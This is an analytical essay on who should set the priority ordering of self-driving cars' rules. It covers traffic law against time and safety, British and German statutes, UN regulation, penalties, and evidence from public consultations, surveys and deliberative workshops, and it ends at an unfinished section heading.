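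A program can get better at predicting people's choices without any change in the ordering. When Chang and colleagues adjusted the numbers inside their rules, such as the minimum clearance, agreement with the judges rose from about 81% to 82% with the priorities unchanged. Redefining "on the correct side of the road" to consider only the centre of the car, not its whole body, reversed 69 of the ordering's choices between trajectories. If the car behaves differently after a correction, a developer therefore has to check whether a priority moved or somebody redefined a rule.

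Chang and colleagues provide the clearest example of a changed rule ordering, though they reordered groups of rules only within single scenarios. Evans and colleagues changed the inferred ranking of a café and a doughnut shop, but for a simulated person whose true tastes the experimenters had assumed. Milli and colleagues used real users' answers to change the ranking of real posts. This changes the goal used to rank the feed, though they did not test the new ranking in a live feed.

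Blair and colleagues improved predictions of what people would say. Their program never produced an explicit ranking of rules, so a developer can't tell whether reflection led anyone to rank the law above convenience. Basu and colleagues showed that recordings of a person's own driving can be the wrong target, which matters to any method that starts from such recordings. They didn't change an ordering or a prediction.

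None of these experiments tested whether people would keep a machine that followed their corrected ordering. For cars, researchers could start with a simulator like Basu and colleagues' and add stop signs, speed limits and a clock. They could fit weights to each person's driving, correct the weights by one of these methods, and let the person ride with both versions for several weeks without knowing which was which. If people still chose the corrected version when they were late, that would be good evidence that the correction had found a priority they endorse.

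## Orderings set by law and regulators

A developer who corrects a learned ordering must still choose which priorities to correct it towards, and drivers disagree about those. Legislators can settle this by requiring every developer to follow the same priority. Britain and Germany have both passed laws that put traffic rules above saving time in self-driving cars. Neither law is as clear about what a car should do when obeying a traffic rule would endanger someone.

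### Safe enough and legal enough

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it passes a self-driving test. It must travel "autonomously", meaning that equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road ready to intervene. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) would fail this requirement because it relies on a watchful driver. The vehicle must also travel "safely", to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

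The last two conditions work as a pair of thresholds. If d measures how dangerous the vehicle is and p is its chance of breaking a traffic rule over some distance, it passes only if

d ≤ d_max and p ≤ p_max.

A good score on safety can't make up for a bad score on legality, or the reverse, so a very safe car that routinely speeds fails the test. The test doesn't cover time or comfort. A manufacturer can pursue them only within the two limits, so the act in effect ranks them strictly below both. Parliament did not put numbers on either limit.

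The act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for safer roads overall and a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This wording resembles the British test for careless driving, which is whether someone drove worse than a competent and careful driver would.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles*, published in June 2026, contains ten draft principles. Principle 1 is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including speed limits, signs and road markings. The next four cover control of the vehicle, hazards, road and weather conditions, and predictable behaviour. Principle 6 is to improve road safety for everyone, Principle 7 is to interact safely with other road users, particularly vulnerable ones, and Principle 8 is to do the same with emergency services.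 Principle 9 is that vehicles should stay within the conditions they were designed for, and Principle 10 concerns where they drive.

Principle 1 overlaps with the act's separate test of legality, so a car that speeds could fail both. It is also stricter than the law for human drivers, because much of the Highway Code is advice. A driver who passes a cyclist with less than the recommended 1.5 metres hasn't necessarily committed an offence, but a self-driving car that did so would depart from Principle 1.

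The Department for Transport rejected the average driver as a standard because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. It also rejected a standard above "careful and competent", arguing that nobody had defined a measurable one and that a higher standard would delay the cars and their benefits.

It also decided against a numerical target, partly because there would be too little data when a car applies for authorisation. A rough calculation supports this. If human drivers cause 5 deaths per billion kilometres, as on the road in the worked trip, a fleet would have to cover about 600 million km without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. The Waymo study that the Department cites covers 56.7 million driverless miles, or 91 million km. Examiners can check much sooner whether a car obeys speed limits, which helps to explain why the draft describes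 behaviour rather than results.

The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. The trade body ITS UK called the draft a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not seem to have published its own response by early December. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the final statement would come before it in 2027. Both Houses must approve the statement before the government can authorise any vehicle under the act.

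### Which drivers count

Under Principle 10, anyone who judges a car's safety by comparing it with human drivers, or by using data derived from them, should use data from comparable places and circumstances. The data should also be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", which makes the principle a regulator's instruction not to copy average conduct.

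Suppose a developer applies the regulator's standard to her demonstrations and keeps only the motorway trips that stayed within the speed limit. A system can't learn from these trips how much saved time would justify speeding, so in practice the limit becomes a strict rule. The regulator has set that part of the ordering by choosing which drivers count.

She would have to discard a lot of data. On British motorways, 44% of freely moving cars exceeded the limit in 2024. If she were learning about stop signs from drivers like those in Tesla's data, she would keep about one in 200 examples. Some of the trips she kept would be lawful only because a slower car was in the way.

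The filter also removes useful exceptions. A strict reading would exclude a driver who edges past a red light to let an ambulance through, so the training data would have no examples of when a careful person bends the rule. The draft doesn't specify whether "follow traffic rules" describes a driver's whole record or only the trip in question. If it means the whole record, someone who speeds on motorways would be excluded even if she is skilled at passing cyclists.

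Principle 10 concerns evidence of safety, so it does not clearly forbid developers from training on everybody's driving. A developer could use data from all drivers to teach the car to judge gaps in traffic, impose the speed limit separately, and then compare the finished car with careful drivers. The requirement for comparable places may matter as much. A company that relied on Californian recordings would have to show that they were a fair guide to driving in Birmingham.

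### When a rule gives way

Suppose an ambulance can get past a self-driving car only if the car mounts the kerb. Principle 1 would keep the car on the road, Principle 8 suggests making room, and Principle 7 protects anybody on the pavement. The draft has no rule for such conflicts. The principles are not numbered by priority, and the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to all ten. In a rulebook the principles would be incomparable, which leaves the choice to manufacturers and the officials who assess their cars.

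The act leaves some room for exceptions, because an acceptably low risk of breaking a rule is not zero. A car that mounted a kerb once in a million kilometres could presumably still pass, whether it did so to make way for an ambulance or for no good reason.

German law ranks some priorities explicitly. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, requires a driverless car to be able to obey traffic rules by itself. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a "minimal risk state", in practice a safe stop (Library of Congress, 2021). When some harm is unavoidable, its accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority and may not weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age.

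The German order therefore places life above other interests, and the law above continuing the journey. At an empty junction the car has to stop. If a lorry blocks a lane bounded by a solid line, the car also stops, but it can then propose a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to allow it. The rankings don't explicitly settle some questions, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to avoid a dented bumper. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) describes the act's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

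*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), written by 14 experts appointed by the European Commission, treats traffic rules as a means to road safety and not an end in themselves. It advises governments and researchers to study where obeying a rule makes people less safe, and to choose among three remedies. Legislators could change the rule, the car could hand the decision to a human, or the car could break the rule and explain why, leaving the courts to decide whether safety justified it.

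The group did not endorse the third remedy in general. It wanted research on how far a machine can weigh one legal or ethical norm against another, and thought a human should take over only with enough time and information to decide responsibly. It gave mounting a kerb for an emergency vehicle as an example of a breach that may be permissible. The group was firm that comfort or efficiency should not justify breaking a rule.

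That excludes the rolling stop, whose main benefit is saving time. It also creates a difficulty when a lorry blocks the lane, because waiting behind it is usually safe. The car would cross the line mostly for efficiency, so by the group's standard it should keep waiting. Changing the rule is the better remedy in this case. British law already lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle when the road is clear, so a car that does this isn't breaking the law. An exception written into law also has to state its conditions, unlike a habit copied from drivers.

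### What happens to tolerance bands

Drivers who slightly exceed the speed limit can usually expect the police to ignore it. The British texts contain no such margin for self-driving cars. Principle 1 covers speed limits but includes no tolerance for exceeding them, and the act lets the transport secretary suspend an authorisation or fine the company responsible after a single infraction.

The words "acceptably low risk" do allow some slack in how often a car breaks a rule, whereas a tolerance band allows slack in how far the car breaks it. A car that plans to do 73 mph on every clear motorway is nearly certain to commit an infraction, so it should fail. Another car might misread one temporary sign in 100,000 km and do 60 in a 40 zone. That car could pass despite a much worse violation, so the safety test would have to catch it.

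A strict speed limit can even lead cars to aim below it. Suppose a car's true speed is normally distributed around its target, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mph. To exceed 70 mph in only about one reading in 740, the car would have to aim for 68.5 mph. The size of this margin would depend on how much risk of exceeding the limit the government considers acceptable.

Officials could bring the tolerance band back by overlooking slight speeding, since the act permits sanctions without requiring them. Drivers who expect the police to ignore 10 mph over the limit still drive at a range of speeds, many of them below the limit, but a developer who knew the margin could set every car in a fleet to its upper edge. Tesla's request in Europe to exceed the limit to keep up with traffic is in effect a request for an official tolerance band. If regulators want to grant one, they would do better to define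 when it applies and how large it is, so that others can challenge the figure.

### Who pays for a strict rule

In the worked motorway example, a passenger whose car keeps to 100 km/h loses 33 seconds. People outside the car can lose more. Suppose a car stops for two minutes behind a parked lorry while it waits for permission to cross the line, and 20 vehicles arrive behind it at a steady rate. Those drivers wait an average of one minute each. If everyone's time is valued at $20 an hour, the car's passenger loses 67 cents and the drivers behind lose $6.67 in total.

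The manufacturer may have little reason to care about the queue behind a waiting car. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can order it to compensate road users for loss, inconvenience or annoyance, but only if these resulted from an infraction or from failing a regulatory requirement. A car that waits lawfully may cause plenty of annoyance without triggering this power. If manufacturers face penalties for crossing the line but none for blocking the street, they will tend to design cars that wait.

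American states mostly hold driverless cars to the ordinary traffic code. Texas, for instance, requires them to be capable of obeying state traffic laws. But that code was written for drivers who can be ticketed. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes driverless cars and human drivers as living in two different legal realities. In Austin, as many as five Waymos blocked police and emergency crews heading to a shooting.

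California changed its rules in 2026. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) reports that Assembly Bill 1777 allows police to issue traffic citations to the manufacturers of driverless cars and provides for electronic boundaries around emergencies. From 2028, a second law will let local authorities fine companies up to $10,000 if their cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (International Business Times UK, 2026). The second law can make companies pay when their cars stop in the wrong place, which the British redress power may fail to do. But it also exempts obstructions of up to 30 minutes, which is a long time for an ambulance to wait.

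A fine can also turn a strict rule into a price for breaking it. If rolling through a stop sign saves three seconds, and an hour is worth $20, each roll saves about 1.7 cents' worth of time. With a hypothetical fine of $200, a company that cared only about money would gain by rolling unless the police caught at least one roll in 12,000. In practice, concern for its reputation and the risk of losing its permit discourage rolling, but citations alone may not.

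Britain's compliance notices avoid this problem. After an infraction, the government can require the company to take steps to make similar ones less likely across all the vehicles it is responsible for. If the company ignores the notice, the government can penalise it further, and ministers can link the maximum penalty to the company's turnover. The company therefore has to change its software and can't just pay and carry on as a fined driver can.

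Strict rules can shift danger, as well as costs, from some people to others. Bonnefon and colleagues wanted a strict order in which no group of road users should face more risk from automated cars than from comparable conventional driving, and benefits such as less congestion should not compensate for more physical harm. They applied this to every new model and software update, so a good fleet average would not be enough. Britain's draft Principle 6 is looser, since its aim is to avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. If a new model cut deaths among car occupants from 100 to 50 but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 11, it would fail the European test set by Bonnefon and colleagues. Under the British draft, the government would have to decide whether one more cyclist death was disproportionate.

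### Slow rules and close relations with industry

Common rules for automated driving take years to write. A United Nations forum approved its first regulation for fully automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a parallel text, for countries such as the United States that approve vehicles differently, took roughly ten years to finalise. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited public comment on that text in the US.

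Draft Regulation 185 isn't yet in force, and the earliest it is likely to take effect is the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be adopted and take effect the same day. This is longer than the estimate of about a month in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Amending the regulation will also take longer than changing how Tesla's cars treat stop signs, which Tesla can do with one software update. Negotiators already plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

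Regulators can move faster when they only have to stop something. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the state's vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard". Britain's act also makes the principles easier to revise than to adopt. Once the first version is in place, a revision takes effect 40 days after the government lays it before Parliament, unless either House objects.

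The other worry is that regulators will adopt the industry's priorities. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to show that their systems obey traffic rules and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful person. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe. The manufacturer therefore writes much of the argument for its own ordering, and the authority judges whether it is convincing. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence by Britain's Department for Transport objected to relying on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny.

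An industry representative told the UN forum that manufacturers were satisfied with the outcome. That is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because a company might welcome any rule that spares it from meeting a different one in every country. The British decision not to demand more than "careful and competent" driving is a better reason for concern. The Department relied partly on the industry's view that a higher standard could not be measured, and partly on the delay it would cause. Those may be good arguments, but companies that want to sell cars soon would make them even if they were bad. Manufacturers also know far more about their systems than officials do, and a safety case does not fully close that gap.

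Like manufacturers, the group Sentient Futures has tried to influence these texts. It proposed that the UN regulation count animals as road users. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the negotiators agreed to discuss it further. Whether animals count as road users affects the ordering, because counting a dog as one may raise the priority a car's software gives to braking for it.

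### One rule for every manufacturer

A developer who sets the ordering alone has the same conflict of interest and answers to fewer people. Nobody votes on the weights in a company's planner, and outsiders usually can't see them. British ministers, by contrast, need Parliament's approval for their principles, have to consult road users as well as companies, and must report every year on how well the cars meet them. Courts can also review regulators' decisions. The Teamsters union is suing California's vehicle department over rules that let companies apply to run driverless heavy trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026).

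If one manufacturer's cars keep to the speed limit, impatient customers may buy from a competitor whose cars don't. Regulators, unlike any single company, can prevent this by holding every manufacturer to the same rule. A common rule could also help drivers who would prefer slower traffic but match the speed around them, because it would slow many cars at once.

The rule will still vary from place to place, because American states have their own traffic codes and local bodies in Britain may have their own priorities. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) lists road danger, congestion, accessibility and the Mayor's transport strategy among the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services.

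Accountability is weakest where the principles conflict. If officials approve one car that mounts the kerb to let an ambulance pass and another that does not move, they have ordered the principles in two different ways without announcing either ordering. Britain's act requires a public register of authorised vehicles and an annual report on their performance, but does not explicitly require either document to explain which principle prevailed. With the final statement in 2027, ministers could publish at least a partial ranking, such as putting injury prevention before obeying road markings, and both Houses would then vote on it.

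## Orderings set by public consultation and deliberation

British ministers who want to rank their safety principles could first ask the people who will share the road with automated vehicles. A poll records the opinions people already hold. A consultation invites anyone with an interest to send in arguments, so it collects reasons without measuring how many people share them. In a deliberative workshop, a small group hears evidence, questions experts and discusses the issue before giving its views. Researchers and officials in Britain have used all three to ask when an automated vehicle may break a rule, and the answers depend partly on the method.

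### Should a car be able to speed a little?

In November 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, began consulting on automated vehicles. They asked whether an automated car should ever exceed the speed limit within the tolerance band set out in police guidance. The band is 10% of the limit plus 2 mph, so it reaches 35 mph on a 30 mph road and 79 mph on a motorway. Of the 123 respondents who addressed the question, about 60 said never and a similar number said sometimes.

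This even split is poor evidence of public opinion. Individuals made up only 17% of the 178 respondents to the whole consultation, while developers and manufacturers made up 15% and safety and road-user groups 9%. A count of replies also gives one car maker the same weight as one cyclist, or as a charity that represents thousands of cyclists.

The RAC, a motoring organisation, measured opinion more directly and sent the Commissions its results. In January 2019 it asked 2,201 motorists on its panel about speeding within the same band. Of these, 68% supported it to keep traffic flowing, 75% to avoid braking sharply at the start of a lower limit, and 85% for safety, for example to overtake quickly and avoid a collision.

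Each question, as the RAC reported it, named a benefit of speeding but no cost. Motorists might have answered differently if asked about a car doing 35 mph past a school to keep up with traffic. Comparing the answers is still informative, because at least 17% of the panel (85 minus 68) accepted speeding for safety but not for traffic flow. These motorists apparently ranked the speed limit below avoiding a crash but above keeping traffic moving.

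### The arguments on each side

The engineering company Amey gave the Commissions an example of speeding for safety. A car on a two-lane motorway is overtaking a lorry doing 56 mph when a broken-down lorry comes into view in the outside lane. The car may have to exceed the speed limit to finish overtaking in time.

By a rough calculation, the tolerance band would rarely help. Suppose the car is doing 70 mph and has to gain 40 metres on the moving lorry before it can pull in. This takes about 200 metres of road at 70 mph, and about 137 metres at 79 mph even if the car could reach that speed instantly. Speeding up therefore helps only if the obstacle is between 137 and 200 metres away. At those distances the car could usually brake instead, since a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 86 metres to stop from 70 mph. A vehicle close behind might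 make hard braking dangerous, but PACTS, a British road safety charity, replied that developers should program cars to avoid such situations.

Avoiding sharp braking is an even weaker reason to let automated cars exceed the limit, because a car that knows where the limit changes can start to slow down before the sign. Traffic flow is a better reason. Transport Canada, Canada's transport department, argued that differences in speed can cause collisions where automated cars mix with human drivers. The insurer Zurich pointed to better safety on the A9 in Scotland after the authorities raised the lorry speed limit from 40 to 50 mph. But crash studies found little extra risk for cars slightly slower than the traffic, and the A9 example supports raising a limit that is too low rather than building machines that ignore it, because the authorities there changed the limit itself.

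Opponents of speeding objected to the tolerance band. PACTS said that the police allow a margin because their equipment isn't perfectly accurate and because they concentrate on serious offences. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor, added two more reasons, inaccurate old speedometers and short lapses of attention. These are reasons not to punish a driver who strays over the limit, and they don't apply to a car that exceeds it by design. The margin also increases the danger to pedestrians, since a car travelling at 35 mph has 36% more kinetic energy than one at 30 mph.

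Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, warned that any tolerance would become the new limit, because manufacturers would compete to make their cars attractive. If regulators then accepted 79 mph as the motorway limit and kept the police formula, tolerated speeds would reach nearly 89 mph. The centre's prediction assumes only that some buyers want to arrive sooner and that software can hold a speed exactly.

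### What the Commissions did with the answers

The same consultation asked whether a car should ever edge through a group of pedestrians at the risk of hurting someone who didn't move. About 60 of 125 respondents were strongly against it, and about 30 argued for it, mostly with conditions. Charles Fox, a researcher who applies game theory to traffic, thought a small but credible threat was unavoidable. If pedestrians learn that a car will always give way, they can step out whenever they like and the car may never get through. The charity DeafblindUK would accept edging only if the car could stop before touching anybody. A threat wouldn't work on its members, because people can't respond to a car they can't see or hear.

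The Commissions also asked whether developers should publish their ethics policies, and 71 of 115 respondents said yes. Many thought companies shouldn't be writing such policies at all. Transport Systems Catapult feared that a car's ethics would become part of its brand, and Fox reported that a manufacturer with an assertive, masculine image had shown some interest in making its cars' behaviour match. But the National Franchised Dealers Association trusted competition to improve the policies.

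In 2019 the Commissions suggested a forum where developers and regulators would discuss how road rules apply to automated vehicles, rather than settling these questions by counting consultation replies. The forum would have an independent chair and report back to the public. One model was Singapore, whose transport authority had just published a technical reference that ranks road rules by importance, with safety as the main objective and traffic flow second.

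Their final report, *Automated Vehicles: joint report* (2022), makes 75 recommendations, including a safety standard set by the transport secretary and a forum on road rules. It has no section on speeding within the tolerance band, a question that had divided respondents about evenly. The government's draft safety principles later omitted the tolerance band.

### A self-driving bus

*Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey with deliberation. The researchers asked people to imagine a driverless 12-seat bus running in a city at up to 25 mph. More than 2,000 people took the online survey, mostly after seeing it on Facebook, and 1,502 gave usable answers. Respondents rated 30 statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). Fifteen people then attended one of two three-hour workshops in London.

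| Statement about the bus | Average agreement, 0–10 |
|---|---|
| It should take more risks, such as pulling into smaller gaps, to make up lost time | 3.4 |
| It should not break road rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.7 |
| It should break road rules to avoid a collision | 7.3 |
| It should take emergency action for a pedestrian even if passengers might be hurt | 7.0 |
| In an unavoidable crash it should protect its passengers first | 5.2 |

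In one example, a bus crossed double white lines to overtake a cyclist and avoid holding up traffic. In the other, a bus swerved across them to avoid hitting a pedestrian. People judged the same breach differently depending on its purpose. Their answers suggest that avoiding a collision ranks above obeying the rules, which ranks above saving time.

Workshop participants also rejected taking risks to save time, though with reservations. When Reed and colleagues described a bus edging into oncoming traffic to keep to its timetable, some participants pointed out that a bus that never edged forward would never leave the junction. One recalled a bus driver edging out this way the day before. Participants seem to have objected to the danger rather than to a bus edging forward slowly and carefully.

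The workshops, however, appeared to contradict the survey on obeying the law. Participants insisted that the bus must stick to the rules, and Reed and colleagues concluded that participants wanted this in all circumstances. Legality came third of eight values in a ranking exercise, just behind the safety of other road users and trust, whereas it was one of the lowest in the survey.

### Why the survey and the workshops disagreed

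Much of the contradiction comes from differences between the questions. The survey described a pedestrian in the road and asked whether the bus should cross a line to avoid hitting her. The ranking exercise defined legality as obeying the rules of the road at all times, and participants had to rank that value as a whole above or below the others. Someone who wants the bus to obey the law except to prevent an injury cannot accurately express this in such a list. One workshop participant made this point, adding that the bus should not break the law but that they could think of situations where it should.

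The main workshop scenario also concerned a bus that took risks to be on time. People who have just discussed breaking rules to keep to a timetable are likely to defend the rules. When participants in the second workshop considered an ambulance stuck behind the bus, most still preferred the bus to obey the law, but one said it depended on the risk of harm to people in either vehicle.

The survey's low score for legality partly reflects how the score was calculated. Reed and colleagues added up agreement with each statement, counting it as positive if the statement favoured a value and negative if it opposed it. If legality depended on only the two statements about double white lines, its score would be (7.7 − 7.3)/2, or 0.2 on a scale from −10 to 10. That would suggest indifference to the law, although the respondents had clear views about when other priorities should override it. Averaging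 over situations removed this information, which a rule ordering needs.

The two workshops were also small, and their published rankings differed. On average, the eight people in the first ranked legality (2.9) above the safety of others (3.6), where 1 is most important. The seven in the second ranked the safety of others (2.1) above legality (3.7). One or two different participants could have reversed either result, so these rankings can't establish what Londoners think, let alone what people across the country think.

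Deliberation may also have changed people's minds, but the study can't show this because the same people weren't asked the same question before and after discussion. Reed and colleagues suspected that participants had pictured the scenarios differently, and recommended showing them simulations instead.

The RAC's results also seem to contradict the survey, since most motorists accepted speeding to keep traffic flowing, while most people in the survey didn't want the bus to break rules to do so. Here too the questions differed. Going slightly over a limit may seem a smaller breach than crossing double white lines, and people may expect more of a bus than of their own car. The RAC asked whether motorists supported breaking a rule, whereas the survey asked whether people agreed that the bus should follow one, and people tend to agree with statements put to them. These two results don't show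 how the British public as a whole ranks traffic flow against the law.

### Six workshops on careful and competent driving

The largest recent British deliberative exercise on this subject is the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). It involved six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the area around the Norfolk village of Acle. Drivers and the 39 non-drivers met separately in each place, so people who mainly walk, cycle or take the bus had their own discussion.

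Participants discussed road safety, watched a video about automated vehicles and questioned an expert. They then considered the Automated Vehicles Act's benchmark of "careful and competent" human drivers. Working in groups, they sorted driving scenarios and pieces of safety evidence. They also completed surveys before and after the workshop.

| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark? | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
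|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38% | 73% |
| Not sure | 45% | 17% |
| No | 17% | 11% |

Agreement that the same standard could apply to human drivers and automated vehicles also rose, from 55% to 89%. Most of the new support for the benchmark came from people who had been unsure, as one would hope from a session that explains an unfamiliar idea.

An explanation by the organisers seems to have changed their minds. At first many participants took "careful and competent" to mean average, which most thought was too low a standard. The facilitators then showed them a graph that ran from dangerous driving up to careful and competent driving, with the average driver below the top. Most participants accepted the benchmark once they understood that it was higher than average. Some wanted a still higher standard, such as a car at least as good as the best 5% of drivers, or one that drives like an instructor.

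The workshops' rejection of the average driver is therefore well supported among these participants, but their approval of the benchmark is less secure because they were judging it as the graph presented it. The British test for careless driving holds every driver to much the same standard as the benchmark, and that doesn't sound like a standard only the best 5% can reach. If regulators applied the benchmark less strictly than the graph implied, participants might withdraw their support.

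Drivers and non-drivers also began from different experiences. Most drivers believed that the majority of British drivers were already careful and competent, while none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Figures for deaths and serious injuries mostly reinforced what people already thought. Those who trusted drivers found the numbers small for the amount of driving people do, while those who didn't found them high. Giving everyone the same facts didn't produce agreement on how much risk is acceptable.

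Participants said more about behaviour than about statistics. Most groups expected automated vehicles to obey the rules, but rural drivers wanted them to cross road markings where safety required it, and rural non-drivers wanted them to break the law only to avoid an accident. This is close to the ordering the bus survey suggested. Rural drivers also worried that rigid rule-following would frustrate other motorists and provoke unsafe driving.

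The session plan included an exercise about travelling to hospital. The Department for Transport published no separate findings from it, so readers can't tell from the exercise whether people would let a car break rules on an urgent trip. Findings on this would have been useful because an emergency is probably a passenger's best excuse for speeding, and passengers who are merely late might claim to have one.

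Participants agreed most clearly about who should set the standards. None suggested that companies should do it, and many objected to the idea without being asked. In the final survey, 35 of the 84 participants said they would most trust independent certification or audits to show that a vehicle was safe, more than twice as many as chose real-world safety data.

### From opinions to a formula

Even clear public opinion must be turned into an ordering before a car can use it. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to do this in *Ethics of automated vehicles*. A government body, with input from citizens and others affected, would define an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of what society wants from the vehicle. The car would then choose the behaviour that scores best on this function given the uncertainty it faces, even if that occasionally means breaking a traffic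 rule to reduce danger.

They thought a car could not learn such a function from examples of driving, because crashes are rare and the examples don't contain the principles behind the right choices. A car that had only copied examples also couldn't justify its decisions after a crash. The function could differ between regions and change over time as governments learn how people respond to the cars. Manufacturers could still sell a sporty car or a gentle one, as long as both stayed within the limits the function set.

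Suppose, as an invented example, that the function adds up penalty points and the car chooses the action with the fewest. An injury that is certain to happen adds 1,000 points, each second of delay adds 0.01, and crossing a double white line adds b. If staying in lane carries a 1% chance of injuring a pedestrian and swerving across the line carries a 0.1% chance, staying scores 10 points and swerving scores 1 + b, so the car swerves if b is below 9. If the car is stuck for 20 seconds behind a cyclist and could cross the line to pass without added danger, waiting scores 0.2 points and crossing scores b, so the car waits if b is above 0.2.

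Any value of b between 0.2 and 9 gives both answers that people preferred in the bus survey. The top of that range is 45 times the bottom, and cars using the two extreme values would behave very differently behind a parked lorry. Asking people only whether a rule should give way can therefore settle the order of priorities in a few clear cases, but it barely narrows the exchange rate.

Reed and colleagues tried to build such a function in their 2023 study but didn't succeed. They concluded that opinions on many topics were too diverse for people to agree on a mathematical description. They did identify some "red lines", including that safety should improve, that the bus should take no risks to save time or money, and that it should protect all road users equally. These rule out some orderings but don't determine which of the remaining ones to choose.

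One suggestion for narrowing the choice is to show people simulated driving and adjust it according to their answers. If one respondent thinks it was safe for the bus to pull into a gap, the next respondent sees a smaller gap. Repeated often enough, this finds a gap that about half of people accept. That number is usable, but it would be imposed on the half who wanted a larger gap. It would also reflect people's mistakes, since someone who misjudges braking distances will misjudge them in a simulation too.

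Each passenger could instead choose. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagined an "ethical knob" with which the occupant decides whether the car favours its passengers, favours others or treats everyone alike, with different insurance arrangements for each setting. Reed and colleagues objected that this places a heavy responsibility on the user, who might choose the selfish setting and cause a pedestrian's death. It would also leave manufacturers to decide what each setting means.

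### Surveys as raw material

The best-known attempt to gather public views on the ethics of automated cars is the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decided whom a car should kill when its brakes failed. In one dilemma, the car can continue straight and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) reports that visitors generally preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though preferences differed between parts of the world.

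Critics such as Hubert Etienne object to basing policy on these answers. According to Reed and colleagues, they argue that the experiment narrows the debate to imaginary or extremely unlikely dilemmas, so wider ethical questions get overlooked. Visitors also knew exactly who would die under each option, information a real car would not have. The people who chose to visit the site, though numerous, weren't a representative sample of any population.

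Ethical dilemmas hardly ever arise on the road, which is the main problem with using people's answers to them to order a car's rules. Every car has to decide many times a day how fast to drive and how much room to leave, and those answers offer little help with these decisions. Several respondents to the Law Commissions made a similar point. Cycling UK, for instance, wanted cars to avoid ethical dilemmas rather than have companies resolve them.

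Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane accept that nobody should turn the Moral Machine's results directly into policy, but they still want to use them. They call their method "collective reflective equilibrium in practice". In ordinary reflective equilibrium, a person revises both their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. The collective version starts with data on what many people think, then looks for coherence between those attitudes, people's behaviour and competing ethical principles. It gives public attitudes little weight where the principles clearly agree and much more where reasonable people disagree.

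Under this approach, a preference for saving more lives would easily become policy, because most ethical theories support some form of it. Visitors to the Moral Machine also tended to save people of higher social status, but that preference would be excluded because hardly any theory supports it. Age is harder to settle because some theories favour the young, who have more life left to lose, others give every life the same claim, and German law forbids cars to weigh lives by age.

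The method could work better on everyday questions than on the dilemmas it started from. For example, 68% of motorists would let a car speed to keep traffic flowing. Someone applying the method would ask how many still support this once they know the risk, whether they would accept it outside their own homes, and whether any principle explains why pedestrians should bear the danger. Support might remain for speeding on motorways but not on residential streets.

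The weakness of reconciling public preferences with principles is that the result depends on who does it. Somebody has to choose the principles and decide when disagreement is reasonable, so two panels of philosophers could start from the same survey and end with different orderings. Reflection can leave even one person undecided, so it may not settle the question for a whole country. A panel could at least publish each step of its reasoning, which would let others see where it overrode a public preference and why.

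### Public input on a chatbot's rules

Outside driving, the AI company OpenAI has compared an existing ordering with public judgement. Its published Model Spec describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 people around the world had ranked possible replies to contested questions and explained their choices. It then looked for differences between their rankings and what the Model Spec implied.

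The participants largely agreed with the document. OpenAI turned their disagreements with it into proposed amendments and adopted some of them, clarifying parts of the text. OpenAI rejected others, including one to allow more political content tailored to particular people, which it declined because it was worried about large-scale political targeting.

This design avoids a problem that hampered the bus study. People judged concrete replies instead of ranking abstract values, so each disagreement pointed to a passage that somebody could rewrite. A car company could do the same by publishing its rulebook, showing people what the car does in a few hundred situations, and listing the cases where most object. But OpenAI wrote the original document, ran the exercise and decided which objections to accept. The company may have been right about political targeting, but the public could only make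 suggestions and so didn't set the ordering.

### Whose majority, and who acts on it

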